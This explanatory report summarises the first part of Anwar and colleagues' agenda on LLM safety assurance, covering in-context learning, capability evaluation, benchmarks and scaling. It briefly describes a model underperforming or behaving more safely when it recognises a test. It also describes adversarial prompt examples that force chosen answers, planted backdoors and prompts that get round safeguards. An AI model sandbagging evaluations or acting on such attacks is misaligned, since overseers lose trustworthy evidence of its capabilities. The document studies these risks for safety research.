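# Open problems in the scientific understanding of large language models, as set out by Usman Anwar and co-authors

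## What does the paper say is not understood, and why would that matter for safety?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable values called parameters. Developers first train it to predict the next word across very large amounts of text, which is called pretraining. In a later and much smaller stage, called finetuning, they train it to follow instructions and refuse certain requests. Users steer the finished model with a prompt, the text they give it as input. Researchers measure its performance with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems with scored answers. The model acquires its abilities through training rather than having them programmed by hand, and developers often cannot predict which abilities will appear or explain how they work.

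*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) sets out 18 obstacles to making large language models (LLMs) demonstrably safe, with 214 related research questions. Its 42 authors posted the paper in April 2024 and published a revised version that September in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR, 2024), which gave it both a Survey and an Expert certification. The paper's three parts cover the scientific understanding of LLMs, the methods for developing and deploying them, and their place in society. This report covers the first part, which contains seven of the obstacles and 68 of the questions.

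Usman Anwar was a second-year PhD student at Cambridge at the time. His supervisor, David Krueger, is the paper's last author, and senior researchers including Yoshua Bengio and Yejin Choi advised on it. In June 2024, Krueger and Anwar (2024) presented the work under the same title on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI alignment. In that post, Krueger credited Anwar with conceiving and leading the project and doing much of the research, writing and editing. Anwar has since turned to studying whether an overseer can catch a model's bad behaviour by reading its written reasoning.

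### What the authors mean by alignment, safety and assurance

All three words have several meanings in the field, so the authors choose one for each. They call a system aligned when it is "trying" to behave as some human intends, and they take that human to be the developer, though the user might want something else. An aligned system can still fail, for instance because it can't do what it is trying to do.

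A system is safe to the extent that it is unlikely to contribute to unplanned, undesirable harm. This definition covers how people deploy and use the system as well as its technical properties. It excludes intentional harm, and the authors set no criteria for what counts as harm. Alignment does not guarantee safety, because a developer with bad intentions could use alignment to make a system more dangerous.

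Assurance is any way of providing evidence that a system is safe or aligned. Anwar and colleagues count scientific understanding as one kind, along with tests of behaviour, explanations of a model's internal processing and a developer's adherence to responsible practices. They open the first part of the paper by arguing that running more tests instead of seeking understanding would probably fail, although a developer could reasonably propose it because understanding is only one of several kinds of evidence.

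### The argument from engineering

Anwar and co-authors begin by noting that engineers rely on the underlying physics to vouch for complex systems such as bridges, aircraft, nuclear reactors and spacecraft. Without that physics, they write, assurance would "perhaps be improbable, if not totally impossible".

Anwar and co-authors write that LLMs also have many traits of complex systems. The main one is emergent behaviour, which in this field usually means capabilities that seem to appear suddenly as developers scale models up. They therefore conclude that evaluations alone may be insufficient, and that researchers need to find out how the behaviour arises.

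A later passage of the paper explains why the complexity of LLMs makes tests insufficient. An account of risk should rest on what a system can do in general, but a test shows only what it did in the cases tried. Engineers use theory to infer general behaviour from test results. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026), a paper on software assurance, gives the example of aircraft designers who used to test a balsa model of a fuselage in a wind tunnel. They could learn about a full-sized aircraft from the results because aerodynamics relates the forces on the model to those on the aircraft. No comparable theory relates an LLM's benchmark score to its behaviour in situations the benchmark does not cover.

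Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, give a more exact reason to doubt that tests are enough on their own. Many settings of a network's parameters usually fit the training data about equally well, and some of them compute their answers in quite different ways. Two networks can therefore match on every training example but give different answers on new ones, and tests that resemble the training data will not reveal the difference.

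They also use a result from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics, to show how training might favour the wrong solution. In Bayesian inference, each candidate solution carries a cost of roughly

n × L + λ × log n,

where n is the number of training examples, L is the solution's average error and λ measures its complexity. The solution with the lower cost is the more probable. Suppose the solution that the developer intended is accurate but complex, and a simpler, misaligned one makes slightly more errors. The penalty for errors grows in proportion to n and the penalty for complexity only with its logarithm, so the intended solution wins eventually. Before that, the simple one can be ahead. If, for illustration, the intended solution has a λ higher by 10 and an average error lower by 0.01, it takes the lead only at about 9,000 examples. If the two make the same number of errors,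 it never does.

This is suggestive at best for real models. The theorem concerns Bayesian inference, but developers train LLMs by gradient descent, which may not reach the same solution, as Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge. The example also assumes that the misaligned solution is the simpler one. Still, it shows how a theory could forecast which solution training will reach, which a test score could not do.

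Safety engineers have run into the same gap. In many industries, a developer has to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965. In aerospace, rail and nuclear power, according to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), such a case depends on showing that the system behaves as specified and that the analysis has covered all the hazards. Both are hard to show for an LLM, because its developers discover its capabilities after training instead of defining them beforehand. Its behaviour also depends heavily on the surrounding software and context, so a case made for one setting may not hold in another.

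*Correctness, confidence, and context* goes further and holds that the statistical basis of LLMs cannot support the hard assurances that safety engineering needs. That seems too strong, because engineers routinely work with probabilities, such as the failure rate of a bridge. But they have good reason to believe the estimated failure rate of a bridge, and do not yet have one for an LLM's.

### Did engineers really need the theory first?

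People made many technologies safe by trying them, watching them fail and fixing what broke, and aviation is the best example. *Moving Fast and Breaking Things* (2019) describes early aviation as an unregulated field of pioneers in which safety was not a core concern. It later became one of the most strictly regulated and least error-prone fields. The paper credits mechanisms and policies that kept avoidable errors from recurring, and dates the notable steps to between 1945 and 1965. On this account, good habits after accidents account for much of the improvement, and LLM developers could adopt the same habits without waiting for a science of LLMs.

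The history of bridges, however, suggests that scientific understanding improves safety. According to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theoretical understanding of civil engineering later brought failures below 0.4% per decade. Materials, inspection and building codes also changed over that period, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of theory. Similarly, high-pressure steam engines transformed industry and transport in the first half of the nineteenth century, but they kept exploding until scientists understood them better.

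Anwar and colleagues make a claim about assurance, which they define as evidence that a system is safe. A developer who wants that evidence before release cannot get it from failures that have not happened yet. This is the best reply they could give to the example of aviation, which became safe through accidents. Nobody could have assured early passengers that flying was safe, because the evidence did not exist until some of them had crashed.

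Trial and error also works best when failures are visible and bearable, and when the thing that failed stays much the same while people repair it. LLMs do poorly on each count:

- A new model may have capabilities that its predecessor lacked, so a clean record does not carry over.
- Many deployed systems share the same pretrained model or close relatives of it, which the authors call foundationality. One flaw can therefore turn up in all of them together.
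- Some flaws resist discovery. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the extreme case of a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a saboteur plants in a model and that is cryptographically hard to detect without the trigger. Attackers also go looking for the weaknesses that testers missed.

Krueger made a related point in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputing a claim that careful engineering can make capability evaluations reliable and robust. He wrote that new ways of drawing capabilities out of a model arrive often and without warning, and gave the example of chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. A system with tools can also do much more than the model alone.

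So the objection refutes the broad claim that nothing complex becomes safe without prior understanding. It is much weaker against the narrower claim about evidence in advance, which matters most where a single failure could do great harm. For everyday faults, such as a wrong answer that a user can spot and report, releasing a model and fixing it later may be adequate. The analogy with engineering also doesn't show that the science will arrive in time, or that it will provide assurance when it does. The authors say that turning such insights into practical recommendations would take further work.

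### The seven challenges

| Challenge | What the authors found unexplained | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | How a model learns a task from its prompt with no change to its parameters, and why training produces this ability | 8 |
| Capabilities | What it means for a model to have a capability, and how to infer one from limited tests | 14 |
| Effects of scale | Why overall performance improves predictably with scale while particular capabilities do not | 18 |
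| Reasoning | Which failures of reasoning are fundamental, and which ones scale or better training would remove | 7 |
| Agents | What new risks appear when a model plans and acts with little supervision | 6 |
| Multi-agent safety | How agents that are safe singly behave together | 9 |
| Safety-performance trade-offs | Where making a system safer makes it less useful, and whether that is avoidable | 6 |

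The counts come from the journal version. The project page lists only seven questions on in-context learning and omits one about which functions a model can learn from its prompt.

These gaps make it harder for developers and regulators to make sound judgements about real systems. A developer who does not know how in-context learning works cannot predict how a prompt will change a model that behaved well in testing, and the prompt might bring out a dangerous capability or get round a safeguard. Anwar and co-authors also worry that reliable overall gains from scale encourage developers to keep building larger models, while the unpredictability of specific capabilities keeps them from anticipating the risks. Reasoning matters for safety because a model that reasons badly makes unsafe mistakes in unfamiliar situations, but good reasoning also makes a misaligned model better at doing harm. If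 designers could measure the trade-offs between safety and usefulness, they could choose knowingly to give up some usefulness in sensitive settings, and regulators could set sensible standards.

Forty-seven of the 68 questions concern the model itself, and only 21 concern agents, groups of agents and trade-offs. This is probably partly because the paper dates from 2024, when the authors could still write that people used LLMs mainly for search and chat.

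### How the authors chose, and what they left out

Anwar and colleagues prioritised challenges that are unambiguous, ready for research and highly relevant to the harms of current and forthcoming models. They meant each question to be about the size of a dissertation. They wanted partly to rebut the idea that worthwhile machine-learning research now takes enormous resources and so is beyond the reach of universities. They mostly ask for qualitative understanding, because they think it often allows generalisations that quantitative analysis does not, and so may hold up better as models change rapidly. They cite Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, who praised this kind of knowledge in their 1975 Turing Award lecture.

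Anwar and co-authors acknowledge that their list is not exhaustive and omits speculative risks, other kinds of AI system, and whole lines of work, such as building systems whose safety can be proved. They also say that better performance might solve or sidestep some of the challenges, that others might change until the current questions about them are outdated, and that new ones might appear. Because they said in advance how the list could become outdated, it is fairly easy to check against later evidence. The drawback of choosing undisputed challenges is that they are not necessarily the important ones, and the risks that most worry some safety researchers are disputed.

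On the Alignment Forum, Krueger and Anwar argued that safety researchers, especially junior ones, were concentrating on a few problems, namely mechanistic interpretability (reverse-engineering a network's internal computations), scalable oversight (supervising systems whose work people struggle to judge) and jailbreaking (getting round a model's safeguards with crafted prompts). They thought the field should work on a wider range of problems, since nobody knows which research will succeed. They gave no count of researchers or papers, so their claim about concentration rests on their impression. They also thought the forum's readers and policymakers were far too optimistic about evaluations, because neither the science nor the engineering of evaluation is mature.

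The post drew little discussion. One commenter liked the agenda but objected to the phrase "safety-performance trade-offs", because people would take it to mean that developers already know how to make a system safe and only need to accept weaker performance. The commenter preferred "trading performance against a lower bound on risk". Krueger replied that when he introduced the term in a set of slides, his example of an "AI system" that maximises safety was a paperweight. He still thought the term was acceptable but hoped for a better one.

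## How does a model learn a task from its prompt?

In-context learning is a model's ability to learn a task from its prompt, with no change to its parameters. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) gives a simple example. The prompt lists a dozen short sentences, each followed by an arbitrary label, such as "bar" after a complaint about cold soup and "foo" after a remark about a gorgeous evening. It ends with a new complaint that has no label. The model answers "bar", although nothing in its training tied that word to complaints.

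Anwar and colleagues worry about safety because a new prompt can change the behaviour of a model that has already passed its tests. The prompt leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so inspecting them again would not show what had changed. Newer models also accept much longer prompts, so they can learn from many more examples. People already use in-context learning to steer models towards good behaviour and to get round their safeguards. An agent that gathers information as it works can pick up new behaviour the same way. The developer may never have seen a capability that appears in response to a prompt, whether the prompt created it or only revealed it.

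### Recognition or learning?

On one account, pretraining exposes a model to an enormous variety of tasks, and the examples in a prompt only indicate which one to perform. Some researchers compare this to inferring the topic of a document. Others think the model retrieves a template from training and fills it with words from the prompt. Anwar and colleagues consider these explanations partial. The explanations cover learning from worked examples, but models also learn from feedback during a conversation. They also do not explain how a model learns several tasks in one prompt or a task that is really new. Some assume that text comes from a much simpler process than the one that produces human language.

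Under the rival account, mesa-optimization, the developer's training algorithm adjusts the parameters until they encode a second learning algorithm, which has its own objective and runs on the prompt. The evidence comes mostly from small transformers, the network design behind most LLMs. For instance, one group proved that a transformer can imitate the training of a small neural network by gradient descent, using two transformer layers for each step. This work shows what transformers can do in controlled conditions, but not that training on ordinary text produces such an algorithm, or for which objectives it could. Even for fitting a straight line, researchers disagree about which algorithm the transformer runs.

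### A worked example

Suppose the prompt contains the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), and asks for the output that goes with 3. A linear model predicts y = w × x, and its weight w starts at 0. One step of gradient descent on the squared error, with step size η, gives

w = η × (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = 10η.

The prediction for 3 is therefore 30η, which is 3 at a step size of 0.1 and 6 at 0.2. It can also be written as a sum over the examples:

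prediction = η × [2 × (1 × 3) + 4 × (2 × 3)].

Each term is an example's output, multiplied by the product of its input and the query.

An attention layer, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions in the prompt, can compute this sum. It compares the query with a "key" at each position and adds up the "values" at those positions, giving more weight to values whose keys match the query more closely. In a linear attention layer, the weight is the product of key and query. If the keys are the inputs 1 and 2, the values are the outputs 2 and 4, and the layer's parameters scale the total by η, the result is exactly the prediction above. So one layer can carry out a step of gradient descent while its parameters stay fixed. Ordinary attention rescales the weights so that they are positive and add up to 1, so its result no longer matches exactly.

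A model that recognises tasks from training could also answer 6, so this prompt can't distinguish the two accounts. Suppose instead that training contained only lines with slopes 1 and 2, and the prompt gives (1, 3) and (2, 6). The closest familiar task has slope 2, so a model that recognises tasks again answers 6. A gradient learner with step size 0.2 reaches w = 0.2 × (3 + 12) = 3 and answers 9.

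Telling one learning algorithm from another is harder. Ordinary least squares, which finds the line with the smallest total squared error, gives the same answers as the gradient step at 0.2 on both of these prompts, but only because of their particular inputs. On the examples (1, 2) and (3, 6), least squares still gives 6, but the single gradient step overshoots to 12.

### Do trained transformers run a known algorithm?

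In *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024) looked for such differences by altering examples. Their study bears on which learning algorithms transformers can implement in context, the third of the 2024 agenda's eight questions about in-context learning. They trained transformers from scratch on linear regression, with 20 input numbers per example and 40 examples per prompt. Some were single linear attention layers, and others had the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, usually with eight layers. They then changed a few examples in the prompt to force a wrong answer of their choosing.

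Earlier work had shown that the linear layer learns to take one gradient step. The new study proved that changing a single example can then force any answer, because the algorithm cannot discard an outlier. In the worked example, with a step size of 0.2, changing the second output from 4 to 49 moves the prediction from 6 to 60.

The GPT-2-style models were vulnerable too. Changing the input of one example was enough to bring the answer close to the target, while attacks that changed only outputs generally had to alter several examples. Training on altered prompts helped considerably, and adding 100,000 steps of it after 500,000 ordinary steps worked about as well as using altered prompts from the start. Training against three altered examples also protected the models significantly against attacks that altered seven. Accuracy on clean prompts fell slightly when the training altered inputs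 and moderately when it altered outputs.

A later proof suggests that such protection can carry over to new tasks. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, studied a family of simple classification tasks in which an adversary alters the query instead of the examples. A deep enough linear transformer trained against such alterations approaches the lowest achievable error on new tasks. Ordinary training cannot achieve this even with unlimited data.

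If two models run the same algorithm, the same altered examples should mislead both. In the regression study, this held fairly well for models with three or six layers trained from different random starting points, but it mostly failed for larger models, even though they shared a design and a training recipe. Alterations that would make a gradient step give a chosen answer did not make the GPT-2-style models give that answer, and alterations transferred poorly between those models and least squares.

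This rules out the claim that the GPT-2-style models compute one gradient step, or least squares, on every input. It is still consistent with a weaker claim, that they come close to least squares on typical prompts and depart from it on unusual ones. That claim is not much use for assurance, since a guarantee proved for least squares would fail on exactly the prompts an attacker would pick. The test also measures only behaviour, and Anwar and colleagues acknowledge in the regression study that the larger models might have learned different algorithms or different versions of the same one.

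### Task diversity and length of training

Which account fits seems to depend on how the model was trained. For *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025), Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues trained small transformers on three kinds of synthetic problem, including linear regression, and varied the number of training tasks and the length of training. They compared the results with two ideal predictors. The memorizing predictor, like the recogniser that gave 6, treats every prompt as coming from a task in the training set. The generalizing predictor allows for any task of the same kind and would give about 9.

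With few training tasks, the transformers behaved like the memorizing predictor, and with many like the generalizing one. In between, they generalized at first and memorized later. Wurgaft and colleagues explain the pattern with a formula for the log odds that favour memorizing:

γ × N^(1−α) × ΔL − ΔK^β.

Here N is the length of training, ΔL is how much lower the memorizing predictor's error is on the training tasks, and ΔK^β is, roughly, its extra complexity. The complexity term is larger early on, so the model behaves more like the simpler, generalizing predictor. The error term grows with training until it outweighs the complexity term, and the model then behaves more like the memorizing one. More tasks make memorizing more complex and so delay the switch. Singular learning theory describes the same kind of tradeoff between error and complexity, except that here the simple solution is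 the one that generalizes.

After fitting the three constants α, β and γ, the researchers could predict the transformers' outputs without looking at their parameters, with an average R² of 0.97 on linear regression (1 would be perfect). This narrows question 1, whether either theory can be extended to the full range of in-context learning. Both theories describe real behaviour, in proportions that depend on training. But the generalizing predictor describes only the answers, which a network might produce without running an optimizer inside. The researchers also chose settings in which two predictors explain nearly everything, and fitted the formula only to tasks from the training set.

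Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a set of Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. The networks used different circuits to memorize and to generalize, and two thresholds in the number of chains separated the outcomes. Below the lower threshold, the network ended up memorizing. Between the two, it generalized for a while and then memorized. Above the upper one, it appeared to keep generalizing indefinitely, probably because it could not store so many chains.

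In-context learning can fade with longer training. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) studied this in a two-layer transformer that learned to label handwritten characters. Each prompt held two labelled characters and a third to classify, and each character kept the same label throughout training. The model could copy the label from the matching example or recall it from training. To find out which it did, the researchers swapped the two labels in the prompt. Early in training, the model gave the label shown with the matching example. By about 20 million training sequences, it mostly gave the label from training, but only if that label appeared somewhere in the prompt.

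The two strategies competed in the first layer but shared the second. The shared layer helps to explain why in-context learning appeared at all. When only in-context learning could solve the task, the network learned very slowly, but it learned faster when given an already trained second layer. The researchers also stopped in-context learning from fading by making the relevant example in the prompt identical to the query. This worked in 12-layer models too, although in-context learning did not fade completely in those models even without the change.

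Anwar and colleagues had hoped for ways to strengthen or weaken in-context learning, and this is one, at least in a toy setting. It is relevant to questions 7 and 8, about which properties of the training data produce in-context learning and how choices in training affect it. But none of these three experiments used ordinary text, so they don't show where an LLM's training data would fall relative to the thresholds.

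### Evidence from trained language models

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) tested 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Attention heads are units that work in parallel within an attention layer. Many researchers had credited in-context learning to induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it. Other heads carry a function vector, a compact representation of the task. Adding this vector to a model's computation can make the model perform the task without examples in the prompt.

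The researchers disabled up to 20% of the heads and measured accuracy on 19 tasks. Accuracy fell sharply when they disabled the function-vector heads. In models above a billion parameters, disabling induction heads did about as little harm as disabling random ones, as long as the researchers spared heads that did both jobs. Earlier studies had reached the opposite conclusion largely because they measured how much better a model predicts words late in a text than early ones, instead of accuracy on tasks. Induction may still matter during training, since many function-vector heads started out as induction heads.

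A function vector could carry either a task the model has recognised or one it has just learned. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, found separate heads for task recognition and task learning in LLMs. Recognition heads move the model's internal state towards the set of possible labels, and learning heads then turn it towards the correct one. In the opening example, recognition heads would roughly narrow the answer to "foo" or "bar", and learning heads would select between them.

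Gao and Gao traced most of that choice through three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. They found that the model builds something like a lookup table:

1. About twenty heads in the middle layers mark each label in the prompt with the class of the sentence before it, such as "complaint".
2. About ninety later heads compare the class of the new sentence with those marks and copy the labels that match.
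3. About two dozen others counteract a bias towards the most recent label.

To test the first step, they replaced one example's sentence with a sentence of the opposite class and kept its label. The odds of the right answer fell by a factor of about 18 on average. Substituting another sentence of the same class made almost no difference.

This mechanism fits partly with each account. The link between "bar" and complaints is new, but the model learned to recognise complaints in pretraining. The lookup also has the same form as the regression sum, since both weight each example's output by how well its input matches the query. In a single attention layer, taking a gradient step and looking up similar examples can therefore be nearly the same computation, so the two theories may be less opposed than they seem.

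These studies make the most progress on question 6, about whether reverse-engineering models can lead to a general understanding of in-context learning. The circuit also appeared in models of one family with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and the same heads still did the retrieval after instruction tuning, which is relevant to question 8. But Gao and Gao studied two-class labelling with at most twelve examples, and a formula they fitted to twelve-example prompts failed on longer ones.

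*Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey from January 2026, still calls the mechanism of in-context learning an open question, and Hill et al. (2026), in *The Illusion of Replacement*, consider the theory unsettled even for the simple functions on which in-context learning succeeds. They point out that language models seem to do arithmetic with a collection of memorized heuristics, which is hard to reconcile with running a general algorithm. There has been less progress on Question 2, how in-context learning differs from other kinds of learning, because these experiments all use examples or sequences rather than feedback or explanations. Question 4 is about finding simple settings that resemble real language better than linear regression does, and labelling sentences is only a modest step in that direction.

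### Could a prompt make a model compute anything?

Question 5 concerns the limits of in-context learning, specifically which functions a fixed model can compute when someone is free to choose its prompt. An early proof that a prompt could make a transformer approximate any function needed a model that stored all the candidate functions in its parameters. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, showed that a much smaller model is enough. A single attention head can approximate any continuous function, given a suitable prefix, which is a series of vectors placed before the input. In the 2024 agenda, Anwar and co-authors, who include Petrov and Torr, point out that the proof relies on hand-built weights that ordinary training may never produce, and on unrealistically long prompts.

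Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, later proved a similar result for a one-layer network whose weights are random and untrained rather than hand-built. Their prompt makes the network average the function's known values, giving more weight to points near the query. Prompt length is still a problem. For a fairly smooth function whose inputs vary in d dimensions, the bound on the error shrinks roughly as n^(−2/(2+d)), where n is the length of the prompt. With ten dimensions, halving the bound takes a prompt 64 times as long.

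Both proofs also let the prompt contain arbitrary vectors, which need not correspond to any words a user could type. Text is discrete, and the review *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures* (2025) reports that no one has yet explored how well prompting can approximate discrete functions. If such a result held for deployed models and ordinary text, no finetuning could guarantee that a model's safeguards would withstand every prompt.

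## Can anyone tell what a model can do, or forecast what the next one will do?

Developers mostly judge what a model can do from its benchmark scores. Anwar and colleagues think safety depends on judging capabilities accurately, because a more capable model can do more harm if it is misaligned. Some capabilities also make a model safer, such as recognising its own uncertainty or inferring what a person wants. But researchers have no agreed definition of a capability. They usually say a model has one if it does well on tasks that seem to need it.

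Suppose a model gets 900 out of 1,000 addition problems right. For each wrong answer, the model might be unable to do the sum, or it might be able to but have misunderstood what the user wanted or learned to refuse. Refusal is unlikely for sums but common for questions about weapons. Safety finetuning often suppresses a capability without removing it, so a low score on a dangerous task may show only that the refusal training worked.

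The average also doesn't show which sums the model got wrong. One model might make mistakes at random, while another with the same score fails whenever it has to carry across several columns. The second model would be useless to someone whose sums all need such carrying, and its score would fall if the benchmark contained more of them. A second benchmark, made up of word problems about shopping, may test the same ability to add, in which case a tester who counts the two results as separate capabilities will overestimate the model.

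Human intuition is a poor guide to what a model can do, because the tasks that are hard for models differ from those that are hard for people. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, counted less accurately when the right answer was an unusual number such as 83 than when it was 100. Google's Gemini 1.5 learned to translate into Kalamang, a language new to it, from teaching material in its prompt, a task that might take a person weeks. Models have improved a great deal since then, but their abilities are still uneven. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, considers Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer, but he still finds areas where it falls well behind people. He says these weaknesses are harder to describe now that they are no longer simple errors.

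Some benchmarks are also faulty. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed eight benchmarks in October 2026. It verified one, found three flawed and lacked the information to judge the other four (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

### Three ways to define a capability

Anwar and colleagues suggest three definitions that might support firmer claims. The first stays close to ordinary testing. A model f has a capability g over a domain A if

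f|_A ≈ g,

meaning that f gives approximately the same output as g for every input in A. For addition, g is the correct sum, and A might be all pairs of whole numbers below 1,000. There are a million such pairs, so a tester could try them all. For numbers of up to 20 digits there are 10^40 pairs, and the tester has to infer most of the results from a sample. That takes a theory of how the model behaves between the tested points, and the claim is only as good as the theory. It also covers nothing outside A.

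Under the second definition, a model can add if any circuit inside it performs addition, even if the model never uses it. A developer who found such a circuit would know that finetuning might bring the capability out, even if the model had failed every test. This definition is hard to apply because circuits are hard to find, and a failed search doesn't show that none exists. It may also be unclear what would count as a circuit for addition, since models seem to use memorized heuristics for arithmetic.

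The third definition comes from psychometrics, the measurement of mental abilities. Researchers give many models the same questions and look for hidden factors that explain why some do better than others. If models that are good at addition also tend to be good at subtraction and percentages, a single factor might explain all three, and a researcher might label it "arithmetic". But the factor may not correspond to anything people would recognise as a capability, and a wrong label would be misleading. The method also relies on differences between models, so it would miss a capability that all of them had to the same degree.

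José Hernández-Orallo, one of the agenda's co-authors, has since worked on scales that people can interpret more easily. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Lexin Zhou, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues rate each test question on 18 scales for how much it requires abilities such as logical reasoning, or particular kinds of knowledge, and place each model's abilities on the same scales. A program then uses the question ratings to predict whether a model will succeed on an unseen question, and they report that it predicts well even on new benchmarks.

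This is progress on question 15, which asks for more detailed predictions than an average score allows. But in the version that *Scales++* (2025) describes, OpenAI's GPT-4o assigns the ratings, from 0 to 5, and such ratings could miss whatever makes a question hard only for a model, like the unusual answer in the counting task. The ability profile also comes from a model's answers, so on its own it can't show whether the model was unable to do a task or refused to do it.

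### Did the prompt reveal the capability or teach it?

A tester can show with a few correct answers that a model has some ability to add. It is much harder to show that a model lacks a capability, as a developer would want to do for a dangerous one, because someone may later find a prompt or a round of finetuning that brings it out. Anwar and colleagues conclude that neither prompting nor finetuning can rigorously establish that a capability is absent.

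It can also be unclear what a model's success on a task shows. A model that only adds can start to multiply when a prompt explains multiplication as repeated addition and gives enough worked examples. The prompt might have revealed a capability that the model already had, or taught it a new one through in-context learning. Question 21 is how to tell these apart, and the agenda suggests information theory as one possible tool. A researcher might, for instance, measure how much of the method the prompt supplies. For safety, the amount of help may matter more than this distinction. A capability that takes an expert's instructions to bring out is less accessible than one that takes a three-word prompt, at least until someone publishes the instructions.

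Scaffolding makes it even harder to tell how much of a system's performance to credit to the model. The Shapley value, from game theory, is one candidate method. It gives each component its average contribution over every order in which the components could be added. Suppose a model alone solves 20% of tasks, its tools alone solve none, and together they solve 60%. The model contributes 20 percentage points if it is added first and 60 if it is added second, so it gets the average, 40, and the tools get the other 20. This divides the credit within one system but doesn't predict how the model would do with better tools.

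A benchmark score measures a model together with its harness, the software that runs it through the test, and the choice of harness can make a large difference. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, using OpenAI's own harness. Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the same model scored 62.7% with a neutral harness.

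Changes over time are hard to interpret for the same reason. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a paid professional. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out, and the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. But the newer models also had stronger scaffolding, so the two figures alone don't show how much of the gain came from the model. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, complains that developers often publish coding scores with very little information about the harness, prompts or tools they used.

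All these measurements assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use. A model that could recognise a test might perform worse on dangerous tasks during the test, or follow its safeguards more carefully. Asking more questions of the same kind would not correct the error. The circuit definition avoids this problem in principle, because a circuit exists whether or not the model uses it during the test.

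### Do benchmark scores predict real work?

Epoch AI has checked benchmark results against its own staff's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave six models tasks such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results as they would grade an employee's. In the first round, in October 2026, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 scored highest, each meeting 65% of the requirements. The graders would still have rejected or sent back every piece of work. The models may have met mainly the easier requirements, so 65% doesn't mean they are 65% of the way to doing the job.

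Epoch also combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Fable 5.1 scored 164. The index therefore placed them close together, as the work test did. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) later tested the newer versions of both models and four other models. None met the standard for an employee, not even the two at the top of the index, so a high place on the index did not mean that a model could do the job.

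This may be partly because benchmark designers favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for the benchmarks. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, add that even benchmarks built from realistic work use well-defined and fairly self-contained tasks. A single index also averages quite different abilities. For example, GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering.

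The October round of Epoch's test had only 11 tasks, all from one organisation. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology, and ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first despite its weakness in software engineering. The leader on a broad test can therefore be a poor choice for a particular job, so someone choosing a model or judging its risks needs a test close to the intended use.

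### Why does scale help so regularly?

Forecasts of future models usually start from scaling laws. As developers add parameters, data and computing power, a model's loss, its average error in predicting text, falls along a smooth curve. Ignoring the part of the loss that no model could remove, the curve is roughly

loss ∝ N^(−α),

where N is the amount of the resource. Anwar and colleagues cite values of α between about 1/20 and 1/10 for LLMs. At 1/10, ten times as much of the resource reduces the loss by 21%, and halving it takes about a thousand times as much. At 1/20, halving it takes about a million times as much.

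Researchers have at least three explanations for this pattern:

- The manifold explanation treats training data as points on a surface with relatively few dimensions, which a larger model or dataset captures in finer detail. It predicts that performance on each example should improve steadily, which does not happen in practice.
- The kernel explanation derives the law from a simpler kind of learning method that very wide neural networks resemble.
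- The long-tail explanation says that text contains a great many separate things to learn, most of them rare. This could also explain why total loss falls smoothly while single skills appear suddenly, since the total averages over so many of them.

Question 23 is whether one theory could unify all three. Question 24 is how to build a theory of the case that matters most for forecasting, in which developers increase model size and data together. The existing theories also assume that the training data stays the same, but in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its own attempts, the data changes as the model improves. Without an explanation of the curve, a developer can extend it but has little basis for saying which changes in training would alter its shape.

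### Do new capabilities really appear suddenly?

Low loss matters to users and regulators only because of what it lets a model do. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues argued that many capabilities, including following instructions and reasoning step by step, are emergent, meaning that they appear suddenly as models get larger. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that some of these jumps come from scoring that gives no credit for partly correct answers.

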